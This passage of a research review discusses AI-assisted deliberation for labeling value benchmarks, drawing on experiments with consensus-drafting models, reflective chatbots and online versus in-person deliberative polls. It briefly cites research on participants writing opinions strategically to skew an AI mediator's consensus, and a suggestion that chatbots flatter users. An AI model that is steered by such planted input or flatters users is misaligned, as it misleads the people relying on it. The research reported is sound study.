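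The groups in the experiments also worked through timed stages together rather than asynchronously. An organizer could spread the stages over a week, but each person would have to return at least three times, to rank the drafts, criticize the winner and rank the revisions. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining bottleneck. AI speeds up the mediator's work, but people must still read, write and come back, so the project has AI agents deliberate in their place.

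Much of the criticism since then concerns the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several objections from 2025. Volpe argued that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already implies a view of what deliberation is for. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) objects to tools that combine people's views without the people meeting, because participants get no practice in handling conflict.

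Volpe's objection matters more for labeling than for lawmaking because a legislature eventually has to adopt one text, while a benchmark can record that people remain divided. A procedure that searches for the wording most people will accept could make them look less divided than they are. *Habermolt* describes an alternative from Fish and colleagues, who work on choosing a set of statements that represents the range of views in proportion. Participants could read the best statement of each position and then answer the item, without a compromise text. The control experiment suggests that their answers might then converge less, which is not a defect in labeling.

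Paid strangers may also try to sabotage AI mediation, since whatever they type becomes input to the model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies how a strategically written opinion can amplify one view, suppress others or redirect the consensus.

### Reflection with a chatbot before the discussion

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 people in the United States, who talked by live text chat in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, federal funding for public broadcasting, or live facial recognition by police.

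Everyone read a short neutral briefing and gave an opinion on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some people talked with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then gave their opinion again, took part in the discussion, and gave their opinion a third time.

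| Preparation | Changed their rating during preparation | Average change during preparation | Average change over the whole session | Narrowing of the group's range during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The last three columns are in points on the seven-point scale, and the range is the distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group. People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but by the end people who didn't use it had moved about as far, and the direction of change did not differ. So the chatbot apparently did not steer people to a different answer, and a label collected this way would be much the same with or without it.

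It is uncertain whether preparing with the chatbot helps groups converge, although the figures in the last column suggest it does and Li and colleagues interpret them that way. The narrowing was statistically significant within each condition, but this does not establish that the differences between conditions were significant. The figures also measure narrowing from the opinions people held after preparing. Writing alone had made people's views more extreme than watching the video had, so those groups had more distance to close.

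The chatbot's clearest benefit was to the discussion itself. Groups that had used it scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which rewards giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of them scored above the median control group. The same model, Gemma 4, both ran the chatbot and scored the transcripts, so the scores may be biased toward a style of argument the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues found the scores consistent with those from another model and with human judgments of 108 messages.

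The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. An organizer could therefore save the chatbot for contested items, where seven extra minutes per person would be easier to justify.

Reflection alone could run asynchronously because it needs no group, but it would replace only part of the discussion. Ratings moved by 0.42 points after people used the chatbot and by 0.24 points after an irrelevant video, so much of the apparent reconsideration may be the ordinary variation in people's answers when they answer the same question twice.

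### A bot that adds missing arguments

A small group may never think of an important argument. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot to suggest arguments that a group had missed. They asked 66 experts for arguments about using AI in healthcare and compiled a list. Groups of four or five people then discussed the topic by text for ten minutes. At minutes 2, 5 and 8, a language model compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted a random missing argument in the form "Have you considered...?"

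The team ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. In the larger one, groups without a bot raised an average of 15.4 distinct arguments. Groups with a bot openly labeled as an AI moderator raised 16.6, and those whose moderator had no AI label raised 17.4. The difference between the labeled and unlabeled moderators was not statistically significant, so organizers can apparently disclose that the moderator is an AI without losing the effect. The bot's role mattered more than its label, since in the same experiment a bot that posed as an ordinary participant did not significantly increase the number of arguments each person used.

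The gain is real but small, about one or two extra arguments for the three the bot posted. The bot did not make participation more equal. In the larger experiment, people with a bot moderator felt they had less opportunity to take part and that the discussion was less representative, perhaps because three interruptions in ten minutes are too many.

Participants in these chats can reply to one another directly, and the bot gives them more arguments to respond to. The bot does not produce a label, so an organizer would have to poll the group afterwards. The experiments measured which arguments people used and how they felt about the discussion, so they do not show whether the extra arguments would change anyone's answer to an item. The bot also needs a vetted list of arguments for every item, as the briefings do.

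### Combining the pieces in Deliberation.io

*DELIBERATION.IO*, by Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, presents an open-source website that lets an organizer combine many of these elements without programming. The organizer arranges modules on a series of pages. Some modules show background text or collect written answers, ratings and multiple-choice answers. Others run a chatbot that asks reflective questions, let participants vote on one another's comments, or show how everyone else has answered. One module can use another's output, so participants can vote on comments that others wrote on an earlier page.

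In the pesticide dealer case, an organizer could show participants the dilemma with vetted arguments, have the chatbot question each of them, collect their written reasons, let them vote on those reasons, and ask everyone to choose one of the four actions. This would label that specific item, and participants wouldn't need to be online at the same time.

Some modules could distort the label. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues showed people how others had answered a question about using the military against peaceful protest, and this increased agreement on protecting the protesters. The display gave numbers but no reasons, so a benchmark builder should withhold such displays until people have given their final answers. The reflective chatbot made people's arguments more thoughtful, but it also shifted the positions they reported. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a group discussion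 followed the chatbot, and final positions were about the same across conditions. Without a later discussion, the label might reflect the chatbot's influence.

The listed modules do not include a reply thread, so participants still cannot argue with one another. An organizer could partly make up for this by showing each person the most popular reason against their choice and asking for a written answer before the final vote. But the person who gave that reason would see the answer only by coming back for another round.

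## Whether opinions change the same way online and in person

Deliberative polling began as an in-person method. Fishkin's center organized more than 50 in-person events between 1990 and 2017, according to Gelauff and colleagues. Much of the confidence in deliberated opinion comes from weekend meetings held in person. Nobody could label thousands of items that way, so the discussions would have to move online. If people change their minds less online, or in a different direction, the labels would partly reflect the medium.

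### Four measures of change

The simplest measure of opinion change is the net shift, the change in a group's average answer. It can be small even when individuals move a lot, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gross change is the average distance that individuals moved, regardless of direction. Change in spread measures whether the answers ended up closer together or further apart, often using the standard deviation.

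Suppose two groups of four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. Both groups start with the same ratings, then one meets in person and the other online.

| | Ratings | Net shift | Gross change | Standard deviation | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | | | 2.2 | 2 of 4 |
| In person, after | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 of 4 |
| Online, after | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

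Both averages rise by one point, but half of the in-person group ends up in favor, compared with all of the online group. A benchmark that recorded support for the proposal would therefore get a different label from each group.

The fourth measure is the difference from a control group. If the deliberators' average goes from $T_1$ to $T_2$ and the controls' from $C_1$ to $C_2$, the estimated effect of deliberating is

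$$E = (T_2 - T_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

If the deliberators' ratings rise by 1 point and the controls' by 0.4, perhaps because of something in the news, deliberation accounts for the other 0.6. The controls can discuss another topic in the meantime. Gelauff and colleagues mention a Norwegian study in which two groups discussed different topics and each served as the control for the other. A benchmark builder could do the same by dividing items among groups, provided that people also answered some items they had not discussed.

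None of the four measures captures whether people changed places relative to one another, the reordering that Goyal and colleagues studied.

### What an equivalence test would require

Most comparisons of online and in-person discussion test whether the two differ significantly. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. Researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, called the margin. They conclude that the settings are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually the 90% interval, lies within that margin.

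For a benchmark, the margin should depend on how much an error in the label changes a model's score. In the train example from SimBench, 80% of people would flip the switch, and a model that predicted 60% scored 33. If 75% of an online group had said they would flip it, the same prediction would have scored 40. A gap of five percentage points between online and in-person answers would change the score by seven points, which is enough to matter.

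If opinion on a yes-or-no item splits evenly and the setting makes no difference, a study would need about 1,700 people in each setting to have an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. People in the same group also influence one another, so their answers are not independent. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05 between members' answers, the study would need about 2,500 people in each setting. Adjusting for people's opinions before deliberating would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how stable those opinions are.

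Proving that online and in-person groups give equivalent labels on each of 10,000 items would be too expensive, but a benchmark builder doesn't need that proof. Groups in both settings could discuss the same random sample of items, and researchers could estimate the typical size of the gap between their labels after allowing for chance. They would have to ignore the sign of each gap, because otherwise an online label five points too high on one item would cancel out a label five points too low on another.

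### The parallel polls of 2003

*Online versus Face-to-Face Deliberation*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, describes two deliberative polls on US foreign policy, each with its own national random sample. One group met in person in mid-January 2003, and the other held its discussions online over the preceding month. Both groups received the same briefing documents and nearly identical questionnaires, and they answered the final survey in the same week. Luskin and colleagues expected the online effects to be similar but smaller.

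*Measuring the deliberative quality of an online experimental mini-public* (Smith, Wales and colleagues, 2009) cites a book by Ackerman and Fishkin, which found that knowledge and policy preferences tended to move in the same direction in online and in-person polls, but that the online changes were "less pronounced". The online participants talked by voice, so typing skill did not explain the difference.

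A weaker effect online would be a problem for labeling, because an online label would then fall somewhere between a quick answer and an in-person one. But the two polls do not isolate the effect of the setting very well. They used separate samples, and the people who agreed to join an online poll may have differed from those who agreed to travel. The polls were also held several weeks apart while the United States was moving toward war in Iraq, and military intervention was on the polls' agenda.

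### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

A better comparison assigns people to settings at random and changes as little else as possible. In *Online Deliberation Design*, Davies and Chandler (2013) separate several choices that the word "online" can obscure, including whether people share a place, take part at the same time, speak or write, and have a moderator. If an experiment changes all of these at once, researchers cannot tell which one mattered.

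The Finnish Citizens' Parliament of November 2023 kept most of them apart. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, give the details. The organizers invited 30,000 randomly selected people, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part, each for one weekend. A lottery decided the setting:

- 200 people met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators.
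- 234 met on Zoom with human moderators.
- 237 met on the Stanford platform with its automated moderator.

Everyone received the same briefing a week ahead and discussed the issues in groups of about ten. Experts answered questions in three hearings. The same people moderated in the hotel and on Zoom, so comparing those two settings nearly isolates the effect of sharing a room. Comparing Zoom with the Stanford platform tests the combined effect of changing the moderator and the software.

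The participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, proposals that had each gathered the 50,000 signatures needed to reach parliament. They answered three surveys before deliberating and one afterwards, and rated their agreement with each initiative from 0 to 10.

| Initiative | Average before | Average after | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug consumption rooms | 5.5 | 6.2 | +0.7 |
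| Legalize cannabis, with age limits | 4.1 | 5.3 | +1.2 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable by adjusting the fuel tax | 7.3 | 6.1 | −1.2 |
| Abolish a tax on diesel vehicles | 6.1 | 4.9 | −1.2 |

All four shifts were statistically significant, and two of them moved the average across the midpoint of the scale. People also learned about the issues, with the share of correct answers to eight factual questions rising from 30% to 56%.

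These figures pool all 671 people. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, by Herne and Grönlund, reports that opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarized in all three settings. It found "slight differences" in how far opinions moved and concludes that the setting did not affect the outcome. *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, by Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, reports that learning was also similar across settings. Both papers analyze the same 671 people, so they count as one experiment.

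The experiment is strong and makes a large effect of the setting unlikely, but it could have missed smaller effects. If we guess that individual changes had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 90% interval for the difference between the hotel and automated groups would extend about 0.4 points either way. That is a third of the shift on cannabis and more than half of the shift on drug consumption rooms. On a yes-or-no item with evenly split opinion, the interval would extend about eight percentage points either way, which is too wide to pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin even if the two groups gave identical answers.

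The trial had no group that only answered the surveys, so the shifts in the table may include some change that would have happened without deliberation. This does not affect the comparison between settings, since the same news reached everyone.

The surveys also contained broader statements about the same issues, such as that cannabis should have the same legal status as alcohol. Grönlund and colleagues combined these into an index for each topic, running from 1 to 4. Opinion on the fuel index moved by 6% of the scale's length, compared with 12% for each of the two fuel initiatives. On drug consumption rooms, opinion moved by about 3% on the index and 7% on the proposal, and on cannabis by about 10% and 12%. Different scales are hard to compare, and an index smooths out individual questions. Still, people moved furthest on the proposals they had come to discuss, which is a reason to be careful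 about treating post-deliberation answers to related questions as deliberated labels.

The settings differed more clearly in how much people liked them. In the hotel, 95% were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93% on Zoom and 83% with the automated moderator. The share who were very satisfied was 70% in the hotel, 46% on Zoom and 39% with the automated moderator. In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, Lovio quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to have much effect on opinions or on people's experience. The satisfaction figures do not fit well with the claim about experience.

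Participants' satisfaction matters less in labeling than in a democratic institution, because an unhappy participant can still give a considered answer. It could matter, though, if labeling a benchmark requires people to come back many times.

### Workshops in Britain and audio groups in Nepal

*We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a more recent randomized comparison by Nesta, the UK innovation foundation. Between July and November 2025, 280 people attended 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services, half of them online and half in person in Newcastle, Birmingham or London. Each workshop lasted three and a half hours, with the same materials and the same team of human facilitators. Both the online and in-person workshops used Nesta's own digital platform.

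The researchers measured five attitudes, including trust in public-sector AI and comfort with it, on scales from 1 to 5. Attitudes shifted by 0.39 points on average, with no significant difference between online and in-person workshops. In-person participants enjoyed the workshops slightly more, rating them 9.26 out of 10, compared with 8.75 among online participants.

Nesta acknowledges that this does not prove the settings are identical, but argues that a design that could detect a half-point difference in enjoyment would probably have detected any sizable difference elsewhere. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because half a point is about 5% of the enjoyment scale, and 5% of a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.2 points, half the average shift. Averaging the five attitudes could also hide differences between settings. If one setting moved every attitude by 0.39 points and another moved only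 one attitude, by almost 2 points, the averages would match.

In May 2025, Mirko Reul and colleagues ran a randomized trial under harder conditions in Nepal, comparing in-person discussion of agricultural policy with discussion on the Stanford platform. The online groups used audio only, and a different final phase replaced the usual drafting of questions to experts. According to the platform's records, 268 people took part online, for an average of just over an hour each. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal.

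This is encouraging for places with slow connections, and it suggests that people can deliberate without seeing one another's faces. But "mostly" allows for exceptions, and a benchmark builder would want to know which questions they occurred on. A replication by a team with no connection to the platform would also be valuable, because Gelauff helped build the platform and coauthored the Nepal study, and Stanford researchers took part in the Finnish project.

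### A large online poll with no in-person group

The most striking results for automated deliberation come from America in One Room: Climate and Energy, the 72-question poll from 2021 discussed earlier. The survey organization NORC recruited 962 people from a nationally representative panel to deliberate in 104 small groups, all with the automated moderator, and a separate sample of 661 people from the same panel as controls. Both samples answered the survey in early August and again in late September.

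The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 propositions, far more than the four or so that chance alone would produce. The changes were almost always toward doing more about climate change. By the end, majorities of Republicans supported serious action to reduce greenhouse gases, and Democrats had become more favorable to new nuclear plants.

The count of 66 is a poor measure of how far the deliberators' opinions moved, because with nearly a thousand people even a small shift is statistically significant. It also compares their answers with their own earlier ones, so finding how much of each shift came from deliberating requires subtracting the change in the control group.

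Nobody in this poll deliberated in person, so it cannot show whether in-person participants would have reached the same conclusions. The organizers had seen similar depolarization in an earlier in-person poll, but that poll covered different topics and different people. The Meta forums that Goyal and colleagues analyzed had no in-person group either. The early Japanese event matched an in-person one on satisfaction and the sharing of speaking turns, as Goyal and colleagues note, but that doesn't show whether opinions changed the same way. The main evidence on whether automated groups change their opinions as in-person groups do therefore comes from the Finnish and Nepali trials.

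### Live and asynchronous discussion

All of these comparisons involve live discussion. Asynchronous discussion would be much easier to organize for thousands of items, but few researchers have randomly assigned people to discuss the same questions live or asynchronously and then compared their opinions. A US trial of four methods for discussing health evidence, described in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), included an asynchronous message board, but its users also met in person before and after using it, so it is hard to isolate the board's effect.

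The largest relevant experiment compared asynchronous discussion with no discussion. Smith and colleagues recruited 6,009 people from a British survey panel and randomly divided them into three groups of about 2,000. The first group could use a moderated forum, where new threads opened every two days with written and video material. The second had the same website and could write posts, but could not see anyone else's. The third only answered surveys. The first two groups spent ten days on antisocial behavior by young people and ten on relations between communities, in one order or the other.

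The middle group is useful because most deliberative polls combine information with discussion. Here, comparing the two websites shows what reading other people's posts adds.

Smith and colleagues published early results for 13 questions on antisocial behavior. They compared everyone assigned to the forum with everyone in the control group and found no systematic difference. On the nine policy questions, the effects averaged 0.049 on the survey's scale, ignoring direction, about what chance would produce in groups this size.

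One explanation is that most people hardly used the forum. Of the 2,004 people assigned to it, 1,073 logged in and only 526 posted anything. The researchers therefore tried to estimate the effect on those who posted. Because people who choose to post differ from people who don't, the researchers needed to compare posters with the members of the control group who would have posted if given the chance. They used a statistical model to infer who those members were from characteristics such as age, education and political interest.

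With this method, the average effect was 0.40 for people who posted on the forum but only 0.06 for people who posted on the website without seeing other posts, even though more of them opened the background material (63%, compared with 40% of forum posters). Smith and colleagues conclude that interaction, rather than information alone, changed people's minds.

The conclusion is plausible, but the estimates behind it are fragile. The model assumes that being assigned to the forum affected only the people who posted. If so, the effect on posters should be roughly three or four times the effect on everyone assigned, since a quarter to a third of them posted. For one question, on providing more activities for young people, the effect on everyone assigned was −0.001, so the effect on posters should also have been close to zero, but the model's estimate was 0.62. On three other questions, the estimates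 for posters and for everyone assigned had opposite signs. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from the model rather than from the random assignment. The assumption is also doubtful because people can change their minds by reading a discussion without posting.

For labeling, the result for everyone assigned is safer to rely on, and it suggests that giving people access to a forum does not turn their answers into deliberated ones. Using only the posters' answers would overrepresent women, older people and people interested in politics, who were more likely to post. A benchmark project could probably get more people to post than this experiment did by paying each person only after they had replied to someone else's argument. The experiment instead gave participants entries in a prize draw for spending time on the site. It is not yet known whether paid replies change minds the way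 live conversation does, but an organizer could test this by randomly assigning people to discuss the same fifty items live or on a forum over a week.

### People who leave and conversations that never happen

Live online events lose people too. Gelauff and colleagues note that people can easily sign up for an online event and then skip it, which makes attendance less predictable. Their records list 1,262 people assigned to at least one room in the climate and energy poll, about 300 more than the 962 in the published sample. For the Finnish event, they list 266 people, compared with 237 in the trial's automated group. These gaps overstate the losses somewhat, because a person who switched devices could appear twice.

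The Finnish figures show how dropout can distort a label without changing anyone's opinion. Young adults' average support for abolishing the diesel tax fell from 5.9 to 4.5, while the oldest participants' average barely moved, from 6.1 to 6.0. Young adults made up 39% of participants but only 24% of the population. The overall average after deliberation was 4.9, slightly in favor of keeping the tax. Weighting the age groups to match the population would raise it to about 5.2, slightly in favor of abolishing it. If online events lose more older people than in-person events do, the two settings could produce opposite results even if each person would reach the same conclusion in both.

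Random assignment keeps the online and in-person groups comparable only if similar people stay in each. In the Finnish experiment, in-person participants had to travel to Helsinki and spend a night in a hotel, while online participants needed a working connection and a quiet place to talk. Grönlund and colleagues report how many people took part in each setting, but not how many the lottery originally assigned to it. A labeling project should publish both numbers, along with the answers that people gave before dropping out.

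Online participants also miss the meals and coffee breaks that people share between sessions at in-person events. Gelauff and colleagues say that they have not managed to reproduce the understanding that grows out of these moments. Similarly, in the Finnish survey, participants who met in person rated the discussions more highly and said they gained more understanding of other people's perspectives. Opinions on the four initiatives still moved in the same direction in both settings, so the informal contact may not have been needed for policy questions with a good briefing. It could matter more for everyday dilemmas such as the pesticide dealer's, where a fair judgment depends partly on imagining an unfamiliar life.

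When deliberation happens in person, people from different groups talk during coffee breaks, and a persuasive argument from one group can quickly reach all the others. That makes the groups' verdicts less independent and the data less clean. Online groups don't mix this way, so their verdicts are closer to independent, at least until the participants hear the same experts.

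## How much discussion time an issue needs

The Finnish participants had a weekend for four proposals. A one-hour session on the Stanford platform gives each item 10 to 20 minutes, and organizers of a labeling project would like to spend even less. Participants read a briefing, think about it, talk in small groups and listen to experts. If only one of these activities changes their judgments, organizers could save time by cutting back the others.

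### Reading, talking and hearing experts

Organizers of most events survey people only before and after the whole program, so researchers cannot separate the effects of these activities. Even the Finnish trial, which ran three surveys beforehand, ran only one afterwards. A few studies separate the effects better.

*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) describes a citizens' jury on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that thinking privately about an issue may matter more than theorists of deliberation assume. If so, a benchmark builder could pay people to read and think about an issue without discussing it in groups.

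One jury of twelve people is weak evidence for that. The information came first, and an early phase may only produce changes that would have happened later anyway, as the reflective chatbot did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The jurors also knew that they would have to discuss the evidence with one another, which gave them a reason to think harder than they would for a survey.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) used a stronger design. In March 2002, 133 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut spent a weekend on two local issues: the level of service at the regional airport, and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. On Saturday morning, half the groups discussed the airport and the other half discussed revenue sharing. Everyone then answered survey questions on both issues before the groups switched. When surveyed,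 both halves had received the same briefing and had time to talk about it at home, so they differed only in which issue they had discussed at the event.

| Average change since the first interview, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Had just discussed this issue | Had just discussed the other issue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing: away from local control, toward non-mandatory sharing | 0.313 | −0.012 |
| Airport: away from expanding service, toward ending it | 0.168 | 0.085 |

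The briefing and the conversations at home had no visible effect on opinion about revenue sharing, but one morning's session moved the half that discussed it first by about 16% of the scale's length. The other half moved by a similar amount after its own session. On the airport, the difference between the halves was not statistically significant, and opinion hardly moved during the rest of the weekend.

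Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Participants also answered more questions correctly about the airport at the start (39%, compared with 25% on revenue sharing). The explanation is plausible, but the study compared only two issues, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

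In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) tested information without organized discussion. They asked a national sample of 2,001 Tanzanians how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. They showed 702 of them a balanced half-hour video, and invited 401 of those 702 to a two-day event with small-group discussions and expert panels. Some weeks later they surveyed people again by phone.

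| Effect compared with the control group, in standard deviations | Video only | Video and two-day event |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Support for exporting gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social spending | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency | 0.02 | 0.14 |

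People learned something from the video, but it did not significantly change any of the five opinion measures. Showing crowdworkers a good briefing is therefore unlikely to produce deliberated answers on a complex policy.

This seems to contradict the Australian result, but the studies define the information and deliberation phases differently. Jurors heard witnesses during the information phase, whereas in New Haven and Tanzania the experts were part of the deliberation. All three results would make sense if questioning experts caused most of the opinion change, but none of the studies separates its effect from that of talking in small groups. Opinions also shifted in the Habermas Machine experiments, which had no experts, but those shifts were modest. A project with thousands of items could not give each one its own expert panel.

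### Two, five, six and twenty hours

The best evidence on discussion length comes from the US trial on health evidence mentioned earlier. Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, recruited 1,774 people in four areas of the country. A control group of 377 only received reading materials, which took about an hour to read. Another 961 people received the same materials and took part in one of four kinds of deliberation.

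Participants discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should ever set limits. Case studies made the question concrete. One compared a distant hospital that performs many operations with a local one that performs few.

| Method | Total time | Group size | Format | Experts | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
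| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | 2 hours | 12 | One meeting in person | None | 1 |
| Online Deliberative Polling | 5 hours | 12 | Four weekly teleconferences | Three, with recorded answers | 1 |
| Community Deliberation | 6 hours | 12 | Two meetings in person, with a message board between them | Two, on the message board | 2 |
| Citizens' Panel | 20 hours | 24 to 30 | Three consecutive days in person | Seven, in person | 5 |

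Carman and colleagues surveyed participants' knowledge and attitudes before and after. The knowledge row of the next table shows the rise in the percentage of correct answers, which was 8.1 points in the control group. The attitude rows show how much further each method moved people than reading alone did, on a five-point scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the control group.

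| Measure | 2 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours | 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in knowledge | 12.5* | 10.7 | 11.6 | 17.2* |
| Knowing the medical evidence is important | 0.04 | 0.14* | 0.11* | 0.27* |
| Research matters more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient | 0.19* | 0.05 | 0.22* | 0.17 |
| Evidence should come before preferences | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23* |

The last row is the best argument for long deliberation. Only the 20-hour panel significantly moved people toward putting evidence before preferences, and Carman and colleagues suggest this attitude may be the hardest of the three to shift. People can easily agree that evidence is important, but putting it first sometimes means overriding what a patient wants.

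The table does not establish how change depends on discussion time. On the third measure, the two-hour groups moved slightly further than the 20-hour panel, whose result was not statistically significant, mainly because it had far fewer participants (98 people in about four panels). On the final measure, the panel and the six-hour groups differ by only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

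Methods of different lengths also differed in nearly every other way. The 20-hour panel had the most experts, larger groups and live questions, so any of these could explain its results. It covered five case studies, which left about four hours for each. The online groups spent all five of their hours on one case study, more time per case than any other method, and changed little. It is unclear from the trial whether their format was less effective or extra hours on a single case did not help much.

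About a third of the people assigned to the five- and six-hour methods never took part, compared with about a quarter of those assigned to the other two methods and 9% of the control group. A labeling project that spreads its discussions over several sessions should expect similar numbers not to take part.

The survey included three questions about the hospital case, the only one that every group discussed. None of the four methods significantly shifted the average answer to any of them. Either the discussion changed few minds, or it moved people in opposite directions and the changes canceled out. This case is the part of the trial most like an item in a value benchmark. Carman and colleagues designed it around a moral trade-off, in which sending patients to the better hospital could leave a town without its own. Some participants cared more about personal treatment close to home than about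 surgical results.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

To build DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues ran an experiment in which 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, such as tax reform or ranked-choice voting, and the rest talked about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on an assigned policy topic from 0 to 10 before and after the chat. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes. The 12 topics covered 65 proposals, or about five per topic, which left about two minutes for each proposal.

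The researchers compared the average shift in opinion on each proposal with the shift in an earlier deliberative poll. The shifts were positively correlated for proposals about US politics and about how chatbots should behave. There was no sign of a correlation among people who had talked about travel. A short conversation about an issue therefore seems to move average opinion in broadly the same direction as a full deliberative poll, although the match may be poor on any particular proposal.

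People's answers became less spread out in the polls, where the standard deviation fell by an average of 0.13 points, but more spread out after the policy chats, where it rose by about 0.1. The rise was statistically significant, but it was not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from asking people the same questions twice. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed in the chats.

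This might be acceptable for a benchmark that records only average opinion, but not for one that records the whole distribution. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots flatter their users, while people with opposing views do not, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The chats were also much shorter than a deliberative poll, so either the lack of time or the lack of opponents could have kept opinions apart. Testing ten-minute conversations between people who disagree would help to separate these two possible causes.

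### Change is not proof of reflection

In most of these results, a changed answer is taken as a sign that deliberation worked. But answers also change for other reasons, as they did after the unrelated video in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, add that groups can push their members toward extremes without much reasoning. Measures of change also miss the reflection of someone who considers every argument and keeps the same opinion.

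Gains in knowledge are another useful sign of effective deliberation, though Carman and colleagues call them necessary but insufficient evidence. People who watched the Tanzanian video, for example, learned from it without changing their opinions. A moral dilemma may contain few facts to test, so researchers could instead ask participants to give the best reason for an action they rejected.

A considered answer should also be fairly stable. The shifts in Tanzania were still visible weeks after the event, so they were probably not a passing reaction to the group. Prejudices can be stable too, so a retest is most informative when it compares deliberated and quick answers to the same item. If the deliberated answers change less over two weeks, the discussion probably helped people settle on a view.

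Niemeyer and colleagues measure whether people's preferences fit their reasons. Each participant rates 20 to 40 statements about an issue and ranks a few possible actions. For every pair of people $i$ and $j$, the researchers calculate how closely the two agree on the statements, $r^{s}_{ij}$, and on the actions, $r^{a}_{ij}$. Both are correlations, running from −1 to 1. The pair's inconsistency is

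$$d_{ij} = \frac{|r^{s}_{ij} - r^{a}_{ij}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose two people largely agree on which considerations matter in the pesticide dealer's case (0.8) but not on what he should do (−0.2). Their inconsistency is 0.71, which suggests that at least one of them has not connected reasons to actions. A pair who agree only slightly on both (0.2 and 0.2) have an inconsistency of 0, because they agree about the action as much as they agree about the reasons. The measure is suitable for contested items because people can be consistent without reaching consensus.

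The index combines all the pairs, and higher scores mean greater consistency. It rose in 16 of 19 deliberative forums. In one study it rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one deliberating group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, while it fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in a control group.

Longer forums did not improve more, but 17 of the 19 lasted between three and four days, so this finding is of little use for planning discussions that last minutes or hours. Consistency rose most in forums that began with more group building, such as having participants work out their own rules for the discussion. A labeling project could do the group building once with a group that returns for many items, which would add little time per label.

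A simpler check uses only people's rankings of the options. In New Haven, the four revenue-sharing options ran along a line from local control through voluntary and state-encouraged sharing to mandatory sharing. A ranking that puts voluntary sharing first and mandatory sharing second does not fit this line, because it skips state-encouraged sharing. Farrar and colleagues calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit a single line. On revenue sharing, this share rose from 52% to 80%, and in each half of the sample it rose mostly in the period when that half discussed the issue.

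On the airport, the share rose only from 77% to 81%. Farrar and colleagues see the high starting figure as another sign that people had already thought about the airport, but part of it is due to the number of options. Four of the six possible rankings of three options fit any given line, compared with only 8 of the 24 rankings of four options. The check could work for the four-action dilemmas in D2VBench, but it would be misleading where the actions differ in more than one way, because thoughtful people might then have no reason to place them on the same line.

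### Short scenarios and complex policies

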